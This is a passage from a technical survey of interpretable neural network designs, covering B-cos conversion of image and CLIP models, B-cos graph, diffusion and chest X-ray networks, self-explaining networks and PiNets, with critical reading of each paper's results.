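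The converted ViT-Tiny is 9.3 points more accurate than the B-cos version trained from scratch, although the two are about the same size and both use B = 2. Training from random weights was therefore probably a large part of why small B-cos transformers lose accuracy, though the converted network also benefits from activation functions. Böhle and colleagues' results had suggested that the cause was too little capacity.

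### When the maps become readable

After conversion, the contribution maps localise about as well as those of B-cos networks trained from scratch. Arya and colleagues also scored the ordinary networks' own linear maps, and their conference talk slides list each network's improvement over these. The improvement ranges from 65.9 to 71.0 points for the four convolutional networks and from 32.7 to 46.9 points for the eight transformers. The two ranges are not comparable, because the transformers were again tested on smaller grids.

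They also ran six post-hoc methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, on the ordinary ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The maps of the two converted networks scored higher than all six and came close to a perfect score, though this again compares different models.

The maps improve much faster than accuracy recovers. Arya and colleagues show coloured pictures of the weights for a goldfinch, a German shepherd, a flagpole and a limousine. Before fine-tuning, the pictures are barely interpretable. After one epoch, they resemble those of a B-cos network trained from scratch. Four examples are weak evidence of how quickly this happens on typical images, but they fit the experiments on B, in which readability depended far more on the network's design than on how gradually the design changed.

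### What the time savings measure

Arya and colleagues report that conversion is 4.7 times faster than training from scratch for DenseNet-121 and 9.0 times faster for ViT-Small. The converted networks matched the accuracy of 90 epochs of training from scratch by epoch 19 for DenseNet-121 and epoch 10 for ViT-Small. (Their results table, which averages three runs, gives epoch 18 and a factor of 5.0 for DenseNet-121.) The average speedup across architectures is 5.2, excluding the two transformers whose converted versions never matched the accuracy of training from scratch.

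The target accuracy in this comparison is that of a B-cos network trained from scratch, which can be low. For ViT-Small it is 69.2%, while the ordinary network used for conversion had 74.4%. The converted ViT-Small reached 75.2% only after the full 90 epochs, as many as training from scratch takes. Conversion therefore saves no epochs for someone who wants the best accuracy in the table, but it produces a more accurate network with the same amount of training.

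The figures also leave out the original training. This is reasonable when the weights are already available, the case Arya and colleagues have in mind. If nobody had trained an ordinary DenseNet-121, training one and then converting it would take longer than training the B-cos version directly.

Readable maps therefore don't require training from scratch, at least for image classifiers. An ordinary network's weights already respond to useful patterns, and brief training with B = 2 and no biases seems enough to align the weights with those patterns. Arya and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary networks are closer to interpretable ones than people had thought. However, the adjustment has to cover the whole network. In the CoDA hybrids, the early ResNet layers stayed frozen, and the good maps did not extend through them.

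### Converting CLIP

The CLIP model turns images and texts into vectors and gives matching pairs similar vectors. It can classify images without training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's. Since training CLIP takes a lot of compute, converting it would be far more useful than converting an ImageNet classifier.

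The dynamic linear map can also explain CLIP's similarity score between an image and a phrase. The phrase's vector stays fixed while the image varies, so the score is a weighted sum of the image vector's entries, which are themselves weighted sums of the input values. Each phrase therefore has its own contribution map. For one photograph, Arya and colleagues show separate maps for "dog", "human" and "flowers". These maps are much more detailed than Grad-CAM's, but they explain only the image side, not how CLIP computed the phrase's vector.

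They fine-tuned one converted version on ImageNet and another on CC3M, which contains about three million captioned images from the web. They compared both with the original CLIP and with Text2Concept, which takes less compute and linearly maps an existing B-cos classifier's features to CLIP's. The comparison covered zero-shot classification and linear probing, which trains a new linear classifier on a model's frozen image features. The table gives average accuracies from the slides for three groups of datasets.

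| Test and data | Text2Concept | Converted, ImageNet | Converted, CC3M | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, natural | 34.6% | 47.2% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Zero-shot, specialised | 34.9% | 34.3% | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| Zero-shot, structured | 9.9% | 10.8% | 11.4% | 10.3% |
| Linear probe, natural | 68.5% | 76.7% | 74.1% | 77.8% |
| Linear probe, specialised | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 85.5% |
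| Linear probe, structured | 43.0% | 48.6% | 48.8% | 48.5% |

In the zero-shot test, the better converted version scores 4.3 points lower than the original CLIP on natural images and 6.2 points lower on specialised ones. Arya and colleagues call this competitive, which is fair given how little data they used, but the drop is larger than for most of the ImageNet classifiers. The zero-shot scores on the structured datasets are not very informative, because the original CLIP is also right only about one time in ten.

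With a linear probe, the losses shrink to 1.1 and 2.2 points. The converted model therefore still extracts most of the image information that CLIP does, and conversion does more harm to the match between image and text vectors. A probe can relearn this match from labelled examples, but zero-shot classification depends on it entirely.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet worked better for natural images and fine-tuning on CC3M for specialised ones, probably because CC3M's captioned images cover a wider range of subjects. On the specialised images, the ImageNet version scored slightly below even Text2Concept. Text models are harder to convert, and *B-cos LM* describes applying B-cosification to them directly as inefficient because their architectures and training procedures differ too much from those of image models.

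## B-cos models for graphs, image generation and chest X-rays

Researchers have also built B-cos networks that classify molecules and other graphs, generate images from text, and diagnose diseases from chest X-rays. Graph networks and image generators receive more than one kind of input, and the linear map explains only one of them. The chest X-ray networks' maps were exact, but a grid pattern made them hard to read until researchers changed the networks.

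### Message passing as a weighted sum

A graph consists of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each node has a list of numbers, its features, which for an atom might encode the element. In each layer, a graph neural network combines the messages from a node's neighbours and computes the node's new list from the result and its old list. A final step turns the nodes' lists into class scores.

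Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, worked out when such a network is dynamic linear. Their recipe is to add up the neighbours' messages and to build every learned step from B-cos transforms. If neighbour j sends the message W(xj)·xj, the sum of the messages is

W(x1)·x1 + W(x2)·x2 + … = [W(x1) W(x2) …] · x

where x is the long list of all nodes' features, and the bracket is one wide matrix. The next B-cos transform multiplies this by another matrix, and the same step works again in every later layer. The class scores therefore equal a single matrix times x. This matrix depends on the features and on which nodes are connected.

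Groß and colleagues applied the recipe to the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which updates node i by

new xi = MLP((1 + ε) · xi + sum of the neighbours' xj)

Here MLP is a small ordinary network, and ε sets how much the node's own features count. The B-cos version replaces the MLP with a stack of B-cos transforms and fixes ε at zero.

Suppose each atom has two features, with carbon encoded as (1, 0) and chlorine as (0, 1). For a carbon atom with one carbon and one chlorine neighbour, the features of all three atoms sum to (2, 1). A B-cos unit with weights (0.8, 0.6) and B = 2 has a dot product of 2.2 and a cosine of 0.984 with this sum, so it outputs 2.16. Its dynamic weights are (0.787, 0.590). Each carbon atom contributes 0.787 and the chlorine atom 0.590, and these three contributions add up to the output. Deleting the chlorine atom would lower the output from 2.16 to 1.28, which is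 more than the atom's contribution, because the cosine would fall too.

In a full network, each node's score is the sum of its features' contributions, and the highest-scoring nodes form the explanation. Groß and colleagues tested only sums and left other ways of combining messages to future work. Averaging over neighbours seems to fit the same proof, since an average is a sum with weights that the graph determines, but it might affect alignment differently.

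Bond types are harder to include. For molecules with several kinds of bond, Groß and colleagues add a vector for the bond to the neighbour's features, giving xj + eji. They write that this preserves dynamic linearity, but the bond terms are biases with respect to the node features, like the positional embeddings in the B-cos vision transformers, so the node contributions need not add up to the class score. They acknowledge that their maps attribute nothing to bond types, but don't report how much of a score the bond terms supply.

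### Graphs with known explanations

Graphs allow a more precise version of the grid pointing game, because one can plant the pattern that determines the class and record exactly which nodes belong to it. Groß and colleagues used three such datasets:

- BA-2Motif has 1,000 random graphs with about 24 nodes on average. Each contains one of two five-node patterns, a "house" or a ring, and the class depends on which.
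- Di-Halo-Benzene, which they built themselves, has 9,000 molecules with about 52 atoms on average. Each contains a benzene ring with two atoms of chlorine, fluorine or bromine attached. The element and the relative position of the two atoms define nine classes, and the correct explanation consists of the six ring carbons and the two attached atoms.
- MNIST-75sp turns handwritten digits into graphs whose nodes are small patches of the image. The correct explanation consists of all the patches that contain ink.

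In Di-Halo-Benzene, the atoms' elements alone separate the nine classes into only three groups, and so do their positions alone. A network has to combine the two to get all nine classes right. This avoids a common flaw in graph benchmarks, where a model can often succeed while ignoring the connections.

The B-cos maps were compared with explanations from three other methods. GNNExplainer runs a separate optimisation for each graph to search for the edges that matter most to a trained network's prediction. Integrated Gradients works as it does for images. Both methods were applied to an ordinary GIN. GSAT is a graph network with a built-in attention mechanism that learns during training which parts of the graph to use.

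The main score compares the nodes in the correct explanation with an equal number of top-ranked nodes. It is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If four of the top five nodes belong to a five-node pattern, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The table gives this score and the time per explanation in milliseconds, averaged over five training runs.

| Explanation | BA-2Motif | Di-Halo-Benzene | MNIST-75sp |
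|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 (291 ms) | 0.36 (316 ms) | 0.34 (327 ms) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.54 (61 ms) | 0.83 (71 ms) | 0.63 (78 ms) |
| GSAT | 0.57 (0.4 ms) | 0.48 (0.4 ms) | 0.61 (0.7 ms) |
| B-cos | 0.84 (0.6 ms) | 0.96 (1.2 ms) | 0.91 (0.9 ms) |

The B-cos maps perform best on all three datasets, by a wide margin on two of them. They are also 60 to 100 times faster to compute than Integrated Gradients and several hundred times faster than GNNExplainer. GSAT is slightly faster than B-cos because it needs no backward pass.

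The gaps are smaller on a more lenient score, the probability that a randomly chosen node from the pattern ranks above a randomly chosen node outside it. On Di-Halo-Benzene, Integrated Gradients scores 0.98 and the B-cos maps score 0.99. Most of the remaining errors of Integrated Gradients are therefore near the cut-off.

The strongest B-cos result, 0.96, comes from the molecules with bond types, where the map is no longer complete, so a map doesn't have to be complete to find the right atoms. Groß and colleagues report that they could not reproduce GSAT's published accuracy with their version of the network, so the GSAT results are probably too low.

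They also point out that these scores measure agreement with the planted pattern, not with what the network used. On MNIST-75sp, a network could reasonably tell a 3 from an 8 by the blank gaps on the left of the 3, and an accurate map of that network would score lower. They consider the B-cos networks' explanations faithful by construction, but the chlorine example shows how far an atom's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it.

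### Prediction accuracy on graphs

The table compares the F1 scores of B-cos networks with B = 2, an ordinary GIN and GSAT. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The PATTERN task is to find nodes that belong to a hidden group. NCI1 and MolHIV contain real molecules screened for activity against lung cancer cells and HIV, respectively. Neither dataset has known explanations.

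| Dataset | Ordinary GIN | B-cos | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PATTERN | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| NCI1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MolHIV | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The B-cos network scores 8 points below the ordinary network on NCI1 and 6 points below it on MolHIV. Groß and colleagues write that B-cos and GSAT trail the ordinary network by similar margins on these datasets, but GSAT trails by only 2 and 4 points. The lead over the ordinary network on MNIST-75sp may also be smaller than it looks, since the ordinary network scores 0.89 to 0.90 in another of their tables.

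The B-cos network's explanations scored well on the tasks where the researchers could check them, and the network lost no accuracy there, but these tasks are artificial or easy. On real molecules, where chemists would want to learn something from the explanations, the network was less accurate and nobody could check them.

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from too little non-linearity. The image classifiers usually had MaxOut or ReLU as well as the cosine factor, but these graph networks have only the cosine factor, so their node updates are linear at B = 1. On NCI1, raising B from 1 to 2 improved the F1 score from 0.58 to 0.70, but accuracy fell slightly beyond that. The image networks, which had MaxOut, gained almost no accuracy from a higher B. On the data with known explanations, the lenient explanation score was about 95% at B = 2 and close to 100% at B = 3.

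### Explaining a generated image by its prompt

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. At each step, a neural network receives the noisy image, the step number and, in text-to-image models, the prompt. It predicts either the clean image or the noise, and a fixed formula uses this prediction to compute a slightly less noisy image.

Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, rebuilt the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, with B-cos layers to measure how much each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) contributes to the finished image. The image is therefore the output being explained, rather than the input whose pixels contribute to a score, as in a classifier.

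The prompt enters the network through cross-attention, which computes

softmax(XQKᵀYᵀ / √d) · YV = A(X, Y) · YV

where X holds the image positions, Y the prompt tokens, and d is a constant that depends on the size of the network. The attention weights A(X, Y) determine which tokens each image position draws on, and YV determines what it takes from them. Bernold and colleagues made V a B-cos layer. As in the vision transformers, attention is then dynamic linear, and the map leaves out a token's influence on the attention weights.

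The noisy image and the step number are a bigger problem. A map of the prompt treats them as constants, so they act as biases, and removing them would leave nothing to denoise. Bernold and colleagues accept that the map is incomplete and try to limit what it leaves out. Many diffusion models add fresh random noise between steps, which no input could explain, so the team uses a sampling method that adds none. Generation still starts from random noise, which the map also leaves out.

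The B-cos diffusion models use the six-channel colour encoding for the network's output as well as its input, because the output of one step becomes the input of the next. Ordinary diffusion noise has a mean of zero, which doesn't suit colour values between 0 and 1, so these models use noise with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The main network predicts the clean image.

The main B-cos network also handles the prompt more simply than Stable Diffusion, which first passes it through CLIP's text encoder. That encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "hat" may also carry information about "green". The B-cos network uses the token vectors from before this mixing and ignores the markers for the start, end and padding of the prompt. It generates 64-by-64-pixel images directly, without the compressed image format that Stable Diffusion uses.

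### How much of the image the map recovers

The product W(x)x, where x is now the prompt, is the part of the image that the map attributes to the prompt. It would equal the generated image if the biases were negligible. In Bernold and colleagues' example, a penguin with a green hat generated in four steps, the product is noticeably darker than the generated image.

They correct this by dividing each reconstructed colour value by the sum of that value and its complement, because the two should add up to 1. The corrected reconstruction closely matches the image, with a mean squared error of 0.0045, or a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range. They conclude that the explanation remains faithful despite the biases.

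However, the correction hides how much of the output the map fails to recover. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 0.6 and a complement of 0.4, and the map recovers only half of each, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing 0.3 by their sum gives 0.6 again, so the corrected reconstruction is perfect although half of the output is missing. The test therefore shows that the map gets the colours about right in this image, but gives little information about how much of the output comes from the prompt. The error of the uncorrected reconstruction would have shown this.

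### Relevance scores for prompt tokens

Computing the whole map for one image would need a backward pass for each of its 24,576 output values. Bernold and colleagues instead add up each token's contributions over all pixels and channels, which takes one backward pass for all tokens together. A token's relevance score is the absolute value of its total, divided by the sum of these absolute values over all tokens in the prompt, so the scores in a prompt add up to 100%.

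The training set had 100,000 captioned images, 20,000 each for bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. Over all these prompts, "flamingo" averages a 27.8% share, "banana" 20.6% and "cat" 15.6%. Less descriptive words score much lower, such as "a" (3.0%), "or" (1.9%) and "stock" (1.3%). The scores hardly depend on how often a token occurs (a correlation of −0.145), but they do depend on the length of the prompt, because a token in a short caption shares the 100% with fewer others.

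The six-channel encoding also limits what these scores can measure. The six values of every pixel add up to 3, so the scores divide up the same total for every image. If the word "green" turns a white pixel green by lowering its red and blue values and raising their complements by the same amount, its contributions cancel and its score does not reflect the change. The scores must still carry some information, since nouns rank far above words like "or", but separate scores for each channel would probably be better.

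Bernold and colleagues suggest using the scores to find images that do not match their prompt. In their example, the network fails to draw a shark, and the token "shark" scores 0.18%. The captions were selected for the five training objects, so the network probably saw few sharks. This supports their idea, but one example cannot show how often a low score goes with a missing object.

A high score is not enough either. One of their images has a purple, cloud-like shape in a corner, and they suspect the network associates purple with the word "flamingo". They also changed single words in the prompt while starting from the same noise. Replacing "flamingo", a high-scoring token, with "pizza" changed the whole picture, while replacing "small" with "big" changed only some colours. Such replacements test the scores more directly than the averages do, but the researchers made only a few, and they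 note that small changes to a prompt can have unpredictable effects.

### Image quality

Bernold and colleagues compared image quality by training an ordinary version of the model on the same data and computing the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 100,000 samples. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. The researchers report on their poster that B-cos networks can produce results similar to the ordinary version's. Predicting the clean image lowered quality, while leaving out the CLIP text encoder slightly improved the FID.

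The comparison provides little evidence about full-size models, because the ordinary version was also small, trained for about three days on one graphics card, and 100,000 images are few for a diffusion model. Bernold and colleagues describe lower image quality as a current drawback of their approach.

The B-cos variant with the best-looking images predicts the noise and uses the full CLIP text encoder, but its map is the least useful. Its reconstruction looks like noise. After the researchers added the initial noise back and adjusted the brightness, the outline of a penguin became faintly visible, but the orange beak and feet showed up as bright blue.

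This variant's relevance scores are also hard to use. The end marker contributes more than any actual word, probably because CLIP trains that token to represent the whole text. The 70 padding tokens together account for about 45% of the total. Bernold and colleagues advise caution with explanations of this variant, although it consists of the same B-cos layers as the main one. Whether the map is informative depends on the network's inputs and what it predicts, as well as on its layers.

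### Grid patterns on chest X-rays

Unlike the maps from the diffusion models, those from chest X-ray classifiers without biases are complete, but they can still be hard to read. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found that the contribution maps of standard B-cos networks were covered in grid patterns. A radiologist checking a diagnosis would have to look past the grid to see which part of the lung the network used.

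The grid comes from the layers that shrink the image. These layers usually apply a filter at every second position, which gives the same result as applying it everywhere and then keeping every second value. Suppose the full result along one row is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Keeping every second value gives 1, 1, 1, or 0, 0, 0 if the layer starts one position later. Either way, the fine pattern becomes a flat area whose brightness depends on where the layer started. This effect, called aliasing, occurs when a signal changes too quickly for the remaining values to represent.

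In a B-cos network, aliasing changes both the dot product and the cosine factor, and therefore W(x). The grid thus correctly shows how the network weighted the pixels. Smoothing the picture afterwards would remove the grid, but the picture would no longer show the weights the network used, so Arya and colleagues changed the network instead.

In the anti-aliased networks, the filter runs at every position, and a separate step then shrinks the result without aliasing. One version of this step, BlurPool, blurs the signal before keeping every second value. With blurring weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the row 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes 0.5 throughout, so the output is the same wherever the layer starts. The other version, ASAP, splits the signal into its frequencies, removes those that the smaller image cannot represent, and converts the rest back. It fades the frequencies out gradually to avoid ripples.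 Both versions are fixed weighted sums, so the map stays exact. The filters run at four times as many positions as before, which must increase the computation in these layers.

### Pneumonia, and several diagnoses at once

Arya and colleagues converted classifiers with ImageNet weights using *B-cosification*, a method from earlier work that Arya also led, and fine-tuned them on two chest X-ray datasets. The RSNA dataset labels whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. VinBigData covers 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and a patient can have several. Both datasets include boxes marking where the findings are.

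B-cos networks need little change to handle several diagnoses at once, because they already train with binary cross-entropy, which allows several logits to be high at the same time. They produce a separate explanation map for each diagnosis.

The table shows pneumonia results for a ResNet-50, averaged over 15 runs. Recall is the share of pneumonia cases that the network finds. AUROC is the probability that an X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. The main setting oversampled pneumonia cases, so the network saw them more often in training than they occur in the data. The last column shows results from the same training without oversampling.

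| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall | Recall without oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5% | 83.3% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| B-cos | 80.5% | 86.7% | 74.8% | 55.6% |
| B-cos with BlurPool | 79.2% | 87.1% | 79.2% | 55.3% |
| B-cos with ASAP | 79.9% | 87.1% | 77.5% | 56.1% |

Arya and colleagues emphasise the higher recall, since a missed pneumonia can be dangerous. But the gain depends on oversampling. Without it (last column), all four networks find about the same share of cases, and the B-cos versions are slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (84.1% against 83.4%). Oversampling made the B-cos networks more likely to diagnose pneumonia, which raised recall and lowered accuracy. The AUROC is better evidence for the B-cos versions because it does not depend on the decision threshold, and theirs is about 4 points higher with or without oversampling.

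Removing the grid lowers accuracy on pneumonia by about a point at most, but the drop is larger with 14 findings. The mean average precision, which summarises how well the network ranks the X-rays for each finding, is 50.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the B-cos version, but falls to 47.8% with the BlurPool filter and 47.6% with the ASAP filter. On ImageNet, where the researchers trained networks from scratch with a single random seed, the two filters lowered the accuracy of the B-cos networks by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

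### Do the cleaner maps find the disease?

Arya and colleagues scored each map by the share of its positive contributions that falls inside the marked boxes, as in the pointing game. A second score measures how well the pixels that reach at least half of the map's maximum overlap with the boxes. The team also applied Grad-CAM to all four networks.

| Pneumonia, ResNet-50 | Share in boxes, own map | Share in boxes, Grad-CAM | Overlap, own map | Overlap, Grad-CAM |
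|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 16.3% | – | 4.4% |
| B-cos | 24.1% | 17.6% | 4.7% | 17.3% |
| B-cos with BlurPool | 20.1% | 14.8% | 10.6% | 15.7% |
| B-cos with ASAP | 21.1% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 22.9% |

The filters roughly doubled the overlap of the B-cos maps, and the improvement over the standard B-cos network was statistically significant in all comparisons. But the share of the evidence inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to 20.1% and 21.1%, so the maps became clearer without locating the disease more reliably. With a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base, this share rose from 18.6% to 20.1% and 21.9%.

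These shares are low. Arya and colleagues report that the boxes cover 11.65% of the image area, so a map with randomly scattered contributions would score about 12%. Their discussion gives a figure of over 50%, but that counts only high-confidence activations. Most of the positive evidence for pneumonia lies outside the boxes. Either the networks use other signs, such as the patient's position or markings on the image, or weak contributions across the whole image add up. The score does not show which explanation is right, and a clinician would want to know.

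The researchers also state that their maps outperform Grad-CAM. This holds for pneumonia when measured by the share of evidence inside the boxes, but Grad-CAM on the same B-cos networks overlaps better with the boxes in every row of the table. With ConvNeXt-Base, the B-cos maps overlap by only 1.4% to 2.1%, compared with 18.7% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. On VinBigData with a ResNet-50, the share inside the boxes is about the same for the B-cos maps (9.0% to 9.9%) and Grad-CAM on the ordinary network (9.4%).

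The overlap score favors Grad-CAM because its broad blobs resemble boxes. A detailed map may have a few pixels so strong that hardly any others reach half of the maximum. The filters may have raised the overlap partly by spreading the contributions more evenly. A box around a cloudy area of the lung is also a crude standard for judging a map with pixel-level detail.

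## Networks that output their own coefficients

In CoDA and B-cos networks, the weights that explain a prediction come from multiplying all the layers together. A more direct design uses one network to compute the weights for each input, then multiplies them by the features and adds up the products. Dynamic alignment units also compute weights from their input, but they do so in every layer, while this design does so once, just before the output.

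### From linear regression to self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient. They let the coefficients depend on the input and replace the raw input values with a small number of learned features, which they call concepts:

f(x) = θ1(x)·h1(x) + … + θk(x)·hk(x)

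Here hi(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the input, and θi(x) is its coefficient. One network computes the concepts, and another computes a separate set of coefficients for each class. Suppose a digit classifier has two concepts, diagonal strokes and closed loops, and gives them the values 0.9 and 0.1 for an image. If the coefficients for the class "7" are 4 and −3, the logit for that class is 3.6 − 0.3 = 3.3.

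If the concepts are the input values, the formula becomes θ(x)ᵀx, which is a dynamic linear network. But the formula alone doesn't make a network interpretable, because almost any function can be written this way. A network with a single input, given the value 2, could compute 10 by an opaque process, then divide by 2 and output 5 as its coefficient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that, without further constraints, such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

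### The stability penalty

Their constraint is that the coefficients should behave like those of a real linear model in the neighbourhood of each input. If the coefficients were constant, the gradient of the output would be θᵀJ, where J is the matrix that records how fast each concept changes with each input value. Training therefore adds a penalty to the classification loss:

λ · ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

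The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the concepts are the raw inputs, J drops out, and the penalty measures the distance between the gradient and the coefficients. A unit that squares its input has coefficient x and gradient 2x, so at x = 3 the distance is 3.

The penalty is weaker than it looks because it requires the coefficients to stay constant at each training input but doesn't specify how far around that input they must do so. A bias-free ReLU network satisfies the penalty perfectly, since its gradient equals W(x), yet W(x) looks like noise and can jump when a small change in the input switches a unit on or off.

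On MNIST, the network without the penalty gave very different, sometimes contradictory explanations for slightly different versions of the same digit. A small penalty made the explanations more consistent. Accuracy fell from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also measured stability by searching near each test input for the change that altered the coefficients most, relative to how much it altered the concepts. Their networks were much more stable than LIME, Integrated Gradients and other post-hoc methods. They used gradients to search their own networks but had to search the other methods by trial and error, with at most 200 tries, so they probably missed some of those methods' worst cases. The real difference in stability may therefore be larger.

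They also tested faithfulness by setting one coefficient at a time to zero and checking whether the predicted probability dropped most for the concepts with the highest coefficients. This test is lenient because zeroing a coefficient subtracts exactly that concept's contribution from the logit and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so much of the agreement follows from the model's design. Removing the diagonal stroke from the image itself would also change the other coefficients.

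### Learned concepts and an attack on them

For tabular data, the columns can serve as concepts. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with risk scores for reoffending, a self-explaining network that used the raw columns reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. Single pixels mean little to people, so for images Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained the concepts together with the rest of the network. A decoder has to reconstruct the image from the concepts, so they must retain information about it, and a sparsity penalty keeps them from overlapping. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show what a concept means by displaying the training images that activate it most.

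The viewer then has to work out what these images have in common. In one MNIST network, a concept that counted strongly towards two predictions seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which occur mainly in sevens. On CIFAR-10, the concepts mostly reflected dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. When the network misclassified a deer as a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background had caused the error. This is plausible, but it depends on the viewer having interpreted the concept correctly.

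Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash showed in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) that the concepts can also change when the prediction doesn't. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST and searched for small changes to an image, at most 0.3 per pixel, that would make its concept values resemble those of a different digit while the network still predicted the original one. In their main example, an altered 9 had concept values close to those of a 2, but the network still classified it as a 9. Across the test set, the altered images' concept values were closer to those of an image of another digit than an unaltered image's usually were to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

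The stability penalty cannot prevent this because it restricts only the coefficients. The stability measure also does not detect it, because it divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts. An attack that changes the concepts a lot and the coefficients very little therefore gets an excellent stability score.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the extreme case on PrototypeDL, an older network that classifies an image by its distances to 15 learned example digits, called prototypes. Its coefficients are the same for every input, so by this measure it is perfectly stable. An unaltered image of a 2 was 0.23 from the nearest prototype of a 2 and 1.10 from the nearest prototype of a 0. After the attack, the distances were 1.12 and 0.94. The network still predicted 2, but in its explanation the closest prototype was now a 0.

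In the attack on the self-explaining network, the coefficients hardly changed, although Zheng and colleagues had expected them to respond as if the altered 9 were a 2. One explanation is that the coefficients largely determined the predicted class by themselves. The coefficient network receives the whole image and outputs 120 numbers (12 concepts for each of ten classes), so it could recognise the digit without the concepts. If so, the concepts matter less to the decision than the formula suggests. Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

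### PiNets

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, make a more basic objection to learned concepts. The last layer of an ordinary classifier already computes a weighted sum of learned features, which is hard to interpret because people don't know what the features mean. A self-explaining network with learned concepts has the same problem and adds a second opaque network to compute the coefficients.

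The objection doesn't apply when the concepts are raw inputs, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed. They avoided raw inputs for images because pixel explanations tend to be noisy. Lobet and Chiaromonte return to raw inputs and try to remove the noise by changing the architecture of the coefficient network.

Their Pointwise-interpretable Networks (PiNets) have four parts. An encoder, such as an ordinary convolutional network, turns the input x into internal features. A decoder turns these features into coefficients π(x), one for each entry of a set of interpretable features z, which the designer chooses and which can be the pixels themselves. In a step that Lobet and Chiaromonte call the second look, the network multiplies each coefficient by its entry in z. The aggregator then adds up the products:

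y = a + b · (π1(x)·z1 + π2(x)·z2 + …)

The constants a and b are optional and don't depend on the input. Suppose three pixels have the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the decoder gives them the coefficients 1, 0.1 and 0. The products add up to 0.95. With a = −2 and b = 4, the output y is −2 + 4 × 0.95 = 1.8. The constant a is a bias, so the pixels' contributions add up to y − a, which is 3.8 here. Unlike the leftover bias term of a ReLU network, a is the same for every image.

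Pixel values sometimes carry little information about the class, because cats, for example, come in many colours. The designer can then use a soft second look, which replaces every entry of z with 1, so that the output depends only on the sum of the coefficients. The decoder then works like a detector, and each coefficient shows how much the network counts that location towards the class.

### Four criteria for explanations

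Lobet and Chiaromonte call an explanation "aligned" if the prediction is built directly from it. This sense of alignment is unrelated to the cosine between weights and inputs. It is one of four criteria they propose for judging explanations.

- A meaningful explanation marks what is relevant to the prediction, in this case the cat.
- An aligned explanation is what the model used to construct the prediction, rather than a later reconstruction.
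- A robust explanation does not depend on context, so removing the litter box should not change it.
- A sufficient explanation contains enough of the image to recover the prediction. The cat's head may be enough and its tail may not.

Robustness is the criterion an exact sum is least able to guarantee. A PiNet could detect the litter box, use it to predict a cat, and then put large coefficients on the cat. The map would show only the cat and still add up to the output exactly. The small network at the beginning had the same limitation, because its map did not show how the input selected the weights.

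To test for this, Lobet and Chiaromonte multiply the image by its own coefficients, run the network again on the result, and measure how much accuracy drops. If the first map left out the litter box, the second run cannot use it. A drop can mean that the explanation is not robust or not sufficient, and they acknowledge that the test doesn't separate the two cleanly. Accuracy should also drop somewhat because the masked images look unlike the training images.

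Testing whether a map is meaningful requires knowing which parts of the image are relevant. The detection score multiplies the share of the relevant area that the map marks by the share of the irrelevant area that it leaves blank. A map that marks 90% of the relevant area and leaves 80% of the rest blank scores 0.72. A map that gives every pixel the same value p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

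### Triangles and the naive decoder

The main experiment uses ToyShapes, a set of artificial images divided into four quadrants, each of which may contain a square, triangle or circle. Sizes and shades of grey vary, and a quarter of the shapes are only outlines. The network must decide whether the image contains at least one triangle, so the correct explanation consists of the triangles' pixels.

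Lobet and Chiaromonte trained 30 networks of each kind on freshly drawn sets of 1,000 images, holding out 200 for validation, and tested them on 1,000 others. As a baseline, they applied Grad-CAM to ordinary convolutional networks with the same architecture as the PiNets' encoder. The PiNets' coefficients lay between 0 and 1, so with non-negative pixel values a map could show evidence for a triangle but not against one.

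The most important result comes from a variant with a naive decoder, a simple layer of ordinary units that has no notion of neighbouring pixels. It classified the images accurately, but its maps detected triangles at a rate close to chance. Lobet and Chiaromonte suggest that the encoder had already classified the image and the decoder only passed on the result. For example, the decoder can output 0.9 for every pixel if the encoder has found a triangle, and 0 otherwise. In an image of 100 pixels, each with a value of 0.5, the sum is then 45 or 0, and the constants a and b turn this into a correct answer. Every contribution in the map is exact, but none shows where the triangle is.

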